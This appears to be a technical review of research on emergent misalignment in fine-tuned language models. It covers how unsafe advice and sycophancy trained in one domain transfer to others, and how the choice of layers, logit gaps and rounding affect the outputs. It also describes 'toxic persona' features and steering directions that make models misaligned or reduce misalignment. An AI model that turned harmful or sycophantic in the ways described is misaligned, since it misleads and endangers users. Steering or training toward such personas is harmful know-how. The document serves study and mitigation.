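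OLMo was also the clearest exception to the shared slope. When the researchers trained on sports and tested on medicine, its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. With an intercept of −1, increasing the in-domain rate from 10% to 90% would raise the out-of-domain rate from 11% to 21% at OLMo's slope of 0.16, and from 7% to 31% at the next-lowest slope, 0.39. A developer with a new model should therefore check the line against a few of that model's runs before relying on it.

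### Which layers the training changes

Most training choices moved models along the line without changing its slope much. For the larger Qwen model trained on medical advice, slopes with LoRA were within 0.13 of those with full fine-tuning, and slopes at different weight decays were within 0.13 of one another. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly reports that the loss on in-domain data seemed to matter more for misalignment than the learning schedule did. Lowering the learning rate or raising the weight decay to reduce unsafe advice on other subjects will usually also weaken the behavior in-domain.

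The choice of layers had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and left the rest unchanged. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 combinations of model and subject pair. In the larger Qwen model, training the last three layers also gave lower slopes than training the full model, by a median of 0.28.

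Training only the first few layers can produce more transfer than training the whole model. When OLMo was trained on medical advice and tested on sports questions, the slope was 1.15 when training only the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for only the last three.

The pooled slopes from medical advice to DIY advice were 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. To turn these slopes into rates, we can suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so an in-domain rate of 90% gives −0.5 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.31 for the first three layers. Φ(0.31) is 0.62, so the model would give unsafe DIY advice 62% of the time. The table also includes a second, lower intercept for the last three layers.

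| In-domain rate | First layers: b = 0.63, a = −0.5 | Last layers: b = 0.37, a = −0.5 | Last layers: b = 0.37, a = −0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 20.3% |
| 90% | 62.1% | 49.0% | 36.1% |

*Out-of-domain rates calculated from the two reported slopes and assumed intercepts.*

If the intercepts were equal, the lines would cross at an in-domain rate of 50%. Below that rate, the method with the lower slope would transfer more, so the slope alone does not show which method is safer. That method's intercept is also lower, so the two methods transfer equally at an in-domain rate of 10% and differ by 26 points at 90%.

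The second version is closer to what Mukherjee and colleagues observed when they compared rates directly. They paired 302 runs that trained the first layers with 302 that trained the last, matching in-domain rates to within two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons on other subjects, training the last layers gave a lower rate by a median of only 2 points. Among the 376 comparisons where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median difference was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower rate 94% of the time. Training the last layers therefore reduces transfer mainly when the model has learned the behavior well. A 28-point gap also requires at least one intermediate rate, which is further evidence that transfer to a domain can be partial.

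The effect of depth also appears outside unsafe advice and without a judge model. The researchers trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. Slopes were again lower when they trained later layers.

### Steering and the unexplained effect of depth

One possible explanation is that certain layers contain features that produce unsafe behavior on many subjects, and training those layers makes the behavior spread. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for such layers by steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations while it generates text. They ran a fine-tuned Qwen model on unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions and, at each layer, took the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers. They then added this difference, at several strengths, to one layer of the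 original model.

The slopes fell almost steadily as training moved from the first layers to the last. The location of these features does not seem to explain this effect. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at a middle layer and often produced little at early or late layers, so if location were the explanation, training the middle layers should presumably have given the steepest slopes. The slopes under steering also showed no consistent trend with depth.

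This result also counts against the simplest alternative, that early changes spread more because they pass through more of the network, because a vector added to an early layer passes through all the later layers too. However, the steering slopes were noisiest at the layers where steering produced few unsafe responses, so a modest trend could have gone unnoticed. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the cause of the depth effect open.

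### Sycophancy, other tasks and longer training

For sycophancy, the in-domain and out-of-domain rates were nearly equal, with a slope near 1, and training the first layers gave similar results to training the last. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that other subjects are effectively in-domain. The prompts may also contribute. In the published examples from both training subjects, users give their names and state a mistaken belief, so a new subject may change little about the model's task.

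Other work supports this distinction between the subject of a prompt and its task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one subject (medicine, finance or sports) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization) at a time. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. Mukherjee and colleagues tested unsafe advice only with requests for advice, so their lines may not predict what happens when a user asks for a summary.

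Experiments on image classifiers also show that the relation is not always a straight line. Miller and colleagues tested tumor-detection models on tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stayed curved, even on the probit scale, for datasets with spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature tends to accompany the right label. A cue that accompanies a behavior throughout fine-tuning is a similar feature, so cue-dependent behaviors may not follow a straight line either.

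In Mukherjee and colleagues' models, longer training raised both rates along the same line. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that models trained on insecure code had usually learned most of the task before they became broadly misaligned. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, while its answers to other prompts were still about as aligned as those of a model trained on secure code. Its alignment then fell sharply. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping training early can preserve most of the task learning while avoiding the misalignment.

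A delay like this can still be consistent with a probit line. With a slope of 0.63 and a very low intercept of −3, the out-of-domain rate is 0.1% at an in-domain rate of 50%, 1.9% at 93% and 14.6% at 99.9%. On an ordinary graph of both rates against time, the model would seem to finish learning the task and only then become misaligned. This may not explain Schreiber and Goldstein's result, because they measured progress on a coding task and average alignment scores, not two rates of the same behavior. They also looked for the last checkpoint without a statistically significant difference, and that test could miss a small amount of misalignment.

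### How all-or-nothing prompts can produce a smooth line

The probit line describes averages over whole domains, so it would look the same even if each prompt switched abruptly from never showing the behavior to always showing it.

Suppose that each prompt has a fixed tendency t toward the behavior, and that the tendencies in a domain follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training of strength s adds s to every tendency. A prompt always shows the behavior if t + s is above a cutoff c, and never does otherwise. The domain's rate is the share of prompts above the cutoff:

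rate = P(t + s > c) = Φ((μ + s − c)/σ).

With μ = 0, σ = 1 and c = 2, the rate is 16% at a strength of 1, 50% at 2 and 84% at 3. The rate rises smoothly because different prompts reach the cutoff at different strengths.

Now take two domains, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Suppose training adds s to the tendencies in-domain and ks out-of-domain. The probits of the two rates are

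z₁ = (μ₁ + s − c)/σ₁ and z₂ = (μ₂ + ks − c)/σ₂.

Solving the first equation for s and substituting the result into the second gives

z₂ = [μ₂ − c + k(c − μ₁)]/σ₂ + (kσ₁/σ₂)z₁.

This is a straight line with slope kσ₁/σ₂. If both domains have the same spread of tendencies, a slope of 0.63 means training shifts the out-of-domain prompts 63% as far as the in-domain ones.

Miller and colleagues proved a related result for classifiers that give each image a definite label, which is either right or wrong. If the images follow normal distributions and the shift between the two sources is random, the accuracies on the two sources still lie close to a probit line.

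Prompts with intermediate rates can produce the same line. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), an earlier study of image classifiers, assumes in one derivation that each model has only a certain probability of classifying a given image correctly. It derives that if image difficulty is normally distributed, the average accuracies again form a straight line on the probit scale.

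Both cases fit into one formula. Suppose that each response adds a fresh random amount to the prompt's tendency, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ν. The domain's rate becomes

rate = Φ((μ + s − c)/√(σ² + ν²)).

If ν is zero, each prompt either always or never produces the behavior. If σ is zero, every prompt in the domain has the same probability of producing it. The domain's average rate depends on σ and ν only through σ² + ν², so domain averages cannot show how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is between responses to the same prompt.

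The fit also does not confirm that the distributions are normal. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that trends can look straight on the probit scale under more general conditions, and that two joined line segments fitted one set of classifiers almost equally well.

The formula helps explain why a stricter judge can greatly lower the measured rates while leaving the relation between domains much the same. Raising the cutoff c changes the intercept but not the slope, kσ₁/σ₂, which does not contain c. Mukherjee and colleagues rescored their medical and DIY responses with GPT-4o and the stricter scoring rules of Betley and colleagues. The highest in-domain rate fell from about 98% to 25%, but the slopes for full-model training stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 across the judging methods they compared.

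### What data would distinguish the two explanations

Sampling several responses to the same prompt can distinguish these two kinds of variation, as in the earlier example of a 50% rate. The table adds a case with both.

| Where the variation lies | Rates of single prompts | Two responses agree | Ten responses all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only between prompts (ν = 0) | 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% |
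| Equally in both (σ = ν) | Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 67% | 18% |
| Only between responses (σ = 0) | All 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report rates for whole domains. Their in-domain rates seem to come from one response per prompt, since the typical gaps between matched runs are about 0.4 or 0.8 percentage points, which is one or two responses out of 256. Sampling a second response to each prompt would distinguish the three rows, because the share of prompts whose two responses agree would have a sampling error of only about 6 points either way.

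Haseeb and Tahir collected eight responses for each of their 168 prompts but report only the pooled rates. Their medical model was misaligned in 26.8% of responses. If each prompt produced either all misaligned responses or none, about 45 prompts would have produced eight and about 123 would have produced none. If every prompt had the same 26.8% probability of a misaligned response, only about 14 would have produced none. Counts of misaligned responses for each prompt would show which of these cases is closer to the model's actual behavior.

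Toxicologists face the same problem with probit analysis, which they developed to study how the share of insects killed by a pesticide rises with the dose. A smooth rise could reflect either fixed differences in tolerance or chance. Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024), in *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, repeatedly gave surviving beetles the same dose. If tolerance is fixed, most beetles that survive the first dose should also survive the second. Among beetles from unsprayed meadows, mortality fell from 53.8% to 18.9% and then 6.7%, as fixed tolerance would predict. Among beetles from sprayed fields, it was 28.1%, 32.8% and 11.8%, which looked more like chance, though only 17 of them received the third dose. Sowa and colleagues think earlier spraying had already killed the most sensitive field beetles and left a group with similar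 tolerances. Repeating a prompt is a cleaner test, because the first response does not change the model or remove any prompts from the sample.

The closest data on language models concern refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B 20 times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge recorded whether the model refused, partly complied or complied. For 68% of the prompts, all 20 decisions were the same. The model refused 83% of the time overall, so if every prompt had that probability of refusal, only about 2.5% would have been refused all 20 times.

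Most of the variation was therefore between prompts, but a strict cutoff does not fit the remaining 32%. Fewer than 16 of the 20 decisions agreed for 89% of the requests that Larsen classed as involving copyright, but for none of the self-harm requests. Some of the variation came from the judge and from the changes in temperature. Larsen also did not fine-tune the model, so a trained behavior could have a different mixture.

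Misalignment rates in fine-tuned models probably also vary between prompts. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room each prompt leaves for a harmful but coherent answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics. After fine-tuning, prompts with higher ratings tended to have higher rates of misalignment. This is evidence against a σ of zero, but it does not show whether any prompt is all-or-nothing.

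Sampling the same prompts repeatedly at successive checkpoints would test this. Each prompt's rate would jump from 0% to 100% if the cutoff were fixed, but would pass through intermediate values if it varied between responses. The range of training strengths that produced intermediate rates would then give an estimate of ν.

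## Near-synonyms: how a smooth change in logits becomes a sudden change in output

When a behavior depends on a single token, the logits can show whether individual prompts switch abruptly, which averages over a domain cannot. Suppose a sentence could end in either "longing" or "yearning", and fine-tuning gradually favors "longing". The probability of "longing" rises along a smooth curve, but under greedy decoding the output switches as soon as "longing" becomes the more likely word. Under sampling, the change looks sudden only if training moves quickly along the steep part of the curve.

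### The probability of one of two tokens

If tokens A and B are the only candidates, softmax gives A the probability exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)), where z_A and z_B are their logits. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_A) gives

p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)),

where g = z_A − z_B is the logit gap. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. It is flat at both ends and steepest at a gap of zero, where its slope is 1/4. When other tokens also have some probability, the formula gives A's share of the probability that A and B hold together.

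The table shows five prompts with different starting gaps, before and after training raises each gap by 3.

| Gap before | Sampling: chance of A | Greedy output | Gap after | Sampling: chance of A | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | B | −1 | 26.9% | B |
| −2 | 11.9% | B | 1 | 73.1% | A |
| 0 | 50.0% | Tie | 3 | 95.3% | A |
| 2 | 88.1% | A | 5 | 99.3% | A |
| 4 | 98.2% | A | 7 | 99.9% | A |

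All five prompts received the same push toward A. Under greedy decoding, the prompt that started at −2 switches from B to A, and the tied prompt now produces A as well. The prompt that started at −4 was too far below zero to switch, so it still produces B, although its chance of producing A under sampling has risen by 25 percentage points. The prompts that started at 2 and 4 already produced A, so their greedy output doesn't change.

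Temperature changes how steep the curve is. At temperature T, the probability of A is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)). To raise this probability from 10% to 90%, the gap g must grow by 4.4 at a temperature of 1, but by only 0.44 at 0.1. Temperature never changes which token has the higher logit.

This fits the earlier model, in which each response adds a random amount to its prompt's fixed tendency. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to the gap, then choosing A if the result is positive. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation between responses to the same prompt but leaves the differences between prompts.

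### Training on ten near-synonyms

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied sentences in which the correct next word competes with a near-synonym. For example, the correct word after "The orphan watched other families through the window with quiet" is "longing" rather than "yearning". They chose ten such contexts by hand and fine-tuned five small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, SmolLM and Pythia series. In some cases the loss fell steadily and the correct word became more probable, but the word still ranked below its competitor. The loss does not show this because it depends on the correct word's probability, not its rank.

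Inside the model, each token has an embedding, much like the ones researchers use to compare whole texts. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni call the cosine of the angle between two embeddings their overlap. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then defined a score, Φ, that compares the correct word g with its competitor c:

Φ = Σᵢ pᵢ(Gᵢg² − Gᵢc²).

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and Gᵢg and Gᵢc are its overlaps with the two words. A token counts in favor of whichever word it resembles more. If all the embeddings were perpendicular, Φ would be the probability of the correct word minus that of its competitor. The researchers say a context "flips" when Φ becomes positive.

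They fine-tuned all the weights of SmolLM-360M for 50 steps and calculated Φ after every step. For "longing", Φ barely changed until step 9, when it jumped by 33.7 times its average change per step. For "purpose", which competes with "meaning", Φ rose from the start, and its largest change was only 4.3 times the average.

| Correct word and competitor | Overlap | Step at which Φ became positive | Largest step ÷ average step |
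|---|---|---|---|
| Longing, yearning | 0.847 | 9 | 33.7 |
| Skepticism, scepticism | 0.652 | 2 | 18.7 |
| Shame, guilt | 0.607 | 6 | 7.3 |
| Relief, joy | 0.385 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Purpose, meaning | 0.303 | 10 | 4.3 |

The jumps tended to be sharper for words with more overlap, but the ratios are spread across the range between the extremes. The researchers used a ratio of 5 to separate sharp jumps from gradual changes, so "relief" barely counts as sharp. The output also flipped at different steps in different contexts, so an average over all ten contexts would rise more gradually than the "longing" curve.

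The learning rate also affected whether the change was gradual or sudden. In tests of five learning rates, the researchers found that changes became sudden when the overlap multiplied by the learning rate exceeded about 0.000007. "Purpose" changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002, where the product is 0.0000061, and jumped at 0.00003, where it is 0.0000091. The threshold is based on this one word at two learning rates, not on a fit to all 50 combinations.

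A logistic curve would explain the effect of the learning rate. If each step raises the gap by 0.1, going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about 44 steps, but if each step raises it by 5, one step can be enough. The effect of overlap is harder to explain. The researchers' derivation implies that training widens the gap more slowly for words with more overlap, which should make the crossing more gradual. They argue that these words also start further from the steep part of the curve, which would explain the quiet period but not the size of the jump. They acknowledge that they did not derive the boundary from this theory.

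### Jumps without any change in the embeddings

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni tested whether the sudden jump came from the model reorganizing how it represents the two words. They repeated the training with LoRA applied only to the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The embeddings stayed fixed, so the overlap between any two words could not change.

Sharp jumps still occurred in some models. Pythia-70M showed them in four of the eight contexts reported, and LLaMA-3.2-1B, which the researchers added for this test, showed them in all ten. A jump therefore does not require the embeddings to change. Even with full fine-tuning, the overlaps in SmolLM-360M moved by less than 0.0002. Fine-tuning instead changes the hidden state from which the model computes the logits.

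In other models, LoRA reduced the number of contexts with a sharp jump to zero, from nine in SmolLM-360M and ten in GPT-2-medium. A likely reason is that LoRA changes the logits more slowly. In SmolLM-360M, LoRA needed a learning rate about 35 times higher than full fine-tuning did to make Φ positive within the training period.

Nobody has explained why LLaMA-3.2-1B kept all ten jumps while SmolLM-360M lost all of its jumps. The researchers first thought that LLaMA might use separate embeddings for reading words and computing logits, which could have left one set free to change, but they found that it uses the same frozen embeddings for both. Adding LoRA to the layer that computes the logits made no difference. They suggest several other differences in architecture but have not tested them. They also do not report how high a learning rate LLaMA needs under LoRA, so its logits may have moved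 further at each step.

### Is the softmax enough to explain the jump?

The researchers attribute the jump entirely to the softmax. They report that at the "longing" jump, the logit gap rose by only 0.009 while Φ rose by 0.69. But the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds 1/4, so a rise of 0.009 in the gap can change a probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

They also report that the probability of "longing" rose from about 50% to 95% in that step. Its odds went from 1:1 to 19:1, so its logit must have risen by about 2.9, the natural logarithm of 19, relative to all the other tokens combined. The figure of 0.009 comes from embeddings rescaled to a length of one, whereas the model's actual logits also depend on the embeddings' lengths. For "ashes", the rescaled gap stayed negative throughout, yet Φ became positive.

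If the reported probabilities are right, the actual logits changed a lot in a single step. Some training steps may have changed them more than others. Training went through the ten sentences in a fixed order, with "longing" fourth and "terror" ninth, so the jump at step 9 would have followed an update on a different sentence. The researchers did not test whether the order matters. Recording the actual logits after each step would show whether they changed smoothly.

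The jump also doesn't reflect a change in the greedy output. A word with a 50% probability is at least tied for most probable, so greedy decoding would probably have chosen "longing" before the jump.

### What the density matrix adds

Prakash and Dontabhaktuni derive Φ from a density matrix, which physicists use to describe a quantum system that may be in any of several states. They use the matrix to combine the probabilities of tokens with the overlaps between those tokens, and do not claim that language models are quantum systems.

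The density matrix captures similarity in meaning, which the probabilities alone do not. A model split evenly between "shame" and "guilt" is less uncertain about the meaning than one split evenly between "shame" and "table", although the probabilities are the same. For two equally likely words with an overlap of 0.85, the density matrix gives 1.16 effective options, compared with 2 for unrelated words. But the calculation needs only probabilities and squared overlaps, so a researcher could do it without the quantum terminology.

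The matrix is less useful for explaining which word the model produces. With an overlap of 0.847, the formula for Φ gives the probability of "longing" a weight of only 0.28. Even if that probability is 95%, Φ should be at most about 0.3, but the paper reports 0.95, which is closer to a plain difference between two probabilities.

Φ can also be negative when the correct word is far ahead of its near-synonym. In Pythia-70M, training raised the probability of "terror" from 0.02% to 7.8%, yet Φ fell to −0.116, which the researchers classify as a failure. Judging from their figures, the near-synonym, "fear", had almost no probability left. Most of the probability was on other tokens, and removing "fear" did not help "terror". An ordinary logit gap between the correct word and its strongest competitor would describe this case more directly.

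The similarity of embeddings affects the output through the logits. If all embeddings have length one and h is the hidden state, the gap between the logits of words A and B is (e_A − e_B) · h. Near-synonyms have similar embeddings, so e_A − e_B is a short vector, and moving h toward e_A raises both logits. When the two words start out equally probable and other tokens have little effect, each step widens the gap in proportion to 1 − G, where G is the overlap. The gap therefore grows about 4.7 times faster at an overlap of 0.30 than at 0.85. This explanation doesn't require a density matrix. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) also uses ordinary vectors to analyze training that favors one response over another, and shows that the preferred response's probability can fall when the two responses are single tokens with similar output vectors.

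The strongest claim for the framework is that researchers used it to predict the LoRA training threshold of a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, to within 2.1% before measuring it. They classified the model by how crowded its embeddings are. Three other models in the same class had standard learning rates that averaged 1.70 times the critical rate, the lowest rate that makes Φ positive in time. The researchers used that average for GPT-Neo-125M and multiplied it by the model's overlap to get the threshold.

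If we calculate only the critical learning rate, the overlap cancels out. The predicted rate is the standard rate of 0.0001 divided by the average ratio of 1.70, or about 0.000059, and the measured rate is about 0.000060. The three ratios in that average were 0.90, 1.37 and 2.83, which individually would have given predictions from 0.000035 to 0.00011. One close result from such a wide range is weak evidence that the method works in general. The researchers also caution that their findings concern near-synonyms and may not carry over to ordinary instruction tuning without new measurements.

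### Small rounding errors and near-ties

Rounding errors provide a simpler test of how the gap between the top two logits affects greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so running a model in a different number format, or processing a prompt alongside others, changes the model's logits slightly. The greedy output should change mainly where the gap was small.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove that the greedy token cannot change if the gap between the top two logits exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. They then ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions in several configurations and compared the first token in each with that of a 32-bit reference.

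| Configuration | Average largest change in a logit | First tokens that changed | Where they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, FP16 | 0.03 | 3 of 500 | Only at gaps below 0.25 |
| 16-bit, BF16 | 0.26 | 6–9 of 500 | Only at gaps below 0.25 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.97 | 22 of 500 | Only at gaps below 1 |
| BF16 with extra rounding in attention | 2.07 | 37 of 500 | Also at some gaps of 1 or more |

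*The FP16 row covers two software configurations and the BF16 row three.*

Larger shifts in the logits changed the first token on prompts with larger gaps, as in the table of equal pushes. But a small gap did not guarantee a different token. BF16 changed the first token on at most 23% of the 39 prompts with gaps below 0.25, since a rounding error can also widen the gap.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares full responses in the two 16-bit formats. TinyLlama gave different responses to 59 of 100 math problems. The average gap was 0.039 where responses diverged and 5.733 at matched positions in responses that agreed. The errors inside the network were about the same size in both groups, so the difference in gap explains why only some responses diverged.

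Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, varied the number of prompts that a small Qwen model processed together. The model's greedy token changed 62 times, always at positions where the gap was below 0.05, though only 4.3% of the positions tested had gaps that small. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced such changes by 22%, probably because it made the model more confident on that kind of text.

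Training can also create near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty meant to push the correct token above its strongest competitor, but it often raised a low-ranked token only far enough to nearly tie with the top one. The median gap between the top two tokens fell from 1.125 to 0.625. Penalizing small gaps between the top two tokens, regardless of which was correct, worked better, but the benefit was mostly limited to text like the training data. A fine-tuned model can therefore give stable greedy outputs in-domain and still be close to switching on other prompts.

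### Behaviors that span many tokens

Most behaviors involve more than one token. If a behavior requires an exact phrase, the model has to choose every token correctly. Suppose a phrase has ten tokens, each with one competitor and the same logit gap over it. The model produces the phrase 0.1% of the time at a gap of 0, 28% at a gap of 2 and 83% at a gap of 4, compared with 50%, 88% and 98% for a single token. Requiring all ten tokens mainly delays the rise, but also makes it somewhat steeper. This effect is one reason some researchers consider sudden new abilities artifacts of the metric.

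However, a change in the greedy token doesn't necessarily change behavior, because few behaviors require exact wording. Replacing "longing" with "yearning" hardly changes what a response means. Du and colleagues ran a three-billion-parameter Qwen model in both 16-bit formats and had it write programs. The two versions were identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% they either both passed the tests or both failed.

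Other token changes have much larger effects. In *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), the internal states of a model running alone and in a batch stayed close until the first token differed. The difference in the final layer then grew at least twelvefold, because the two runs were continuing different texts. On a set of math problems, Du and colleagues found that the same Qwen model's answers switched between right and wrong on 19% of problems when they changed formats. Its accuracy rose only from 27% to 28%, because the gains and losses nearly canceled.

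A response can also change direction without any rounding error. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the resampling from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* on multiple-choice questions, with many more samples. With few samples, the distribution of final answers seemed to fluctuate throughout the response, but many of these apparent jumps were sampling noise. When they used hundreds of samples, the distribution was mostly smooth except at a few forking points, where it could shift sharply after a single token.

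Training can affect a long response through a small share of its tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The next-token probabilities were nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at considerably more positions.

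The team then generated responses with the original model, replacing some tokens during generation with the trained model's choices. Accuracy rose as more tokens were replaced, and replacing a small fraction was enough to recover the gains from training. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's responses removed those gains. Averaging the logit gap over a whole response could miss such a change, so researchers need to measure the gap at the tokens that determine the outcome.

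## Internal directions and features behind a transferred persona

The logit gap shows when one output replaces another, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice makes so many unrelated answers more harmful. Fine-tuning may move the model's activations along a direction that already represented a malicious or reckless character. Activations can move any distance along a direction, so if this explanation is right, sharp changes in behavior must have some other cause as well.

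### Directions and features

At each token, each layer passes on a hidden state, which is a vector h with 5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space, and the dot product h · v measures how far h extends along it. Researchers usually find a direction for a behavior by taking the difference in average activations between responses with and without it, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues built "persona vectors" in 2025 by prompting a model first to show a trait and then to suppress it. With these vectors, they could predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused.

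Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α is the strength. Ablation replaces h with h − (h · v)v, which removes the component of h along v.

A feature differs from a direction in having a cutoff. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. It gives each feature a score, and a feature with a low score is silent. In a simple version, the feature's activation is

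f = max(0, e · h − θ),

where e is the vector that computes the score and θ is the cutoff. If θ is 2, scores of 0.5 and 1.9 both give an activation of 0, while a score of 2.5 gives 0.5.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which keeps the 64 most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero. Whether a feature is kept therefore depends on how strongly the others respond. This cutoff can make a feature appear suddenly even when the activation h changes smoothly. The language model doesn't use the autoencoder, so movement along a feature's direction can affect the model's output while the feature is still set to zero.

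Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

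### What a rank-one update adds

The simplest LoRA update has rank one. Its two matrices are then just vectors, a and b, and the layer computes

W₀x + b(a · x),

leaving out the constant scaling factor. The dot product a · x measures how strongly the input matches a, and the layer adds b in proportion. If a · x is 2 on a medical question and 0.5 on a cooking question, the medical question gets four times as large a push along b, but the cooking question gets one too.

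The formula has no threshold, so the added output changes smoothly when x does. Earlier layers can still make x very different for two similar prompts. But if the model responds sharply to a smooth change in x, the sharpness must arise in later layers or at the output, where softmax and greedy decoding can turn a small shift into a different token.

Training can still make the update grow abruptly, because it changes a and b together. In a toy case where a and b are single numbers that start at 1 and 0, and each grows at a rate equal to the other, their product is 1.8 at time 1, 13.6 at time 2 and 101 at time 3. A fixed steering vector whose strength grew at a constant rate of 1 would reach only 1, 2 and 3. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, a research update, reports a difference of this kind, in which LoRA adapters went through a sudden transition during training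 but a trained steering vector did not. The researchers attribute the transition to several components learning at once.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of misalignment. In earlier experiments, some of the same researchers had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice using only nine rank-one adapters, each in a different layer. They then tried to classify the model's responses using the scalar a · x from each adapter. Two adapters mainly separated medical from non-medical misalignment, while six others helped to separate misaligned from aligned responses outside medicine. The adapters were only loosely specialized, since even the best classifier was right only 69% of the time.

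The group also computed a direction by subtracting average activations on aligned responses from those on misaligned responses. Adding it to the original model's activations made up to 50% of responses misaligned. Ablating each layer's own direction in the nine-adapter model reduced misalignment from 11.25% to zero. Ablating a single direction taken from that model also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on extreme-sports advice.

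However, directions that look unrelated can produce the same behavior. The group trained a single rank-one adapter whose b vector caused misalignment, as did the direction from the averages, though the two were almost perpendicular (a cosine of 0.04). Their effects on later activations were more similar, with a cosine of 0.42.

Estimates of how much the internal changes from different datasets overlap also depend on the measurement. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared the activation shifts in models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned responses. The cosine similarity between the financial and sports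 directions was 0.57, but it fell to 0.04 after they corrected for variation that all activations share. The persona is probably a group of partly overlapping directions.

### How behavior changes along the direction

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes steering in a simplified model that computes its logits directly from h, by multiplying it by a matrix W. Steering changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv, so each logit changes linearly with α. Softmax then makes the total probability of tokens that express the target concept rise along an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models supported the paper's predictions.

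According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the position of this curve depends on the context, so prompts can switch at different strengths.

Measured misalignment also rises gradually with steering strength. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and extracted the directions that separated the two conditions. Adding these directions to the same model at increasing strengths, without fine-tuning, gave misalignment rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same size had no effect. At the next strength, many responses became incoherent, but 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

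These rates are averages over 83 prompts, so the prompts could still have switched one at a time. Nadaf's fine-tuned model provides better evidence about individual prompts. It was misaligned in 27.7% of responses overall, ranging from zero on some prompts to nearly half on others. If each prompt were all-or-nothing, some would have been at 100%.

The measurement scale also affects the curve. *PERSONA* (2026) steered personality traits and gave the model a standard questionnaire. Scores changed in proportion to steering strength for every vector except "dependable", which leveled off. A questionnaire score can show a shift too small to move a response past a cutoff. Nadaf also found that the judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a misalignment rate with a cutoff of 30 mostly counts how often the judge gave one particular score.

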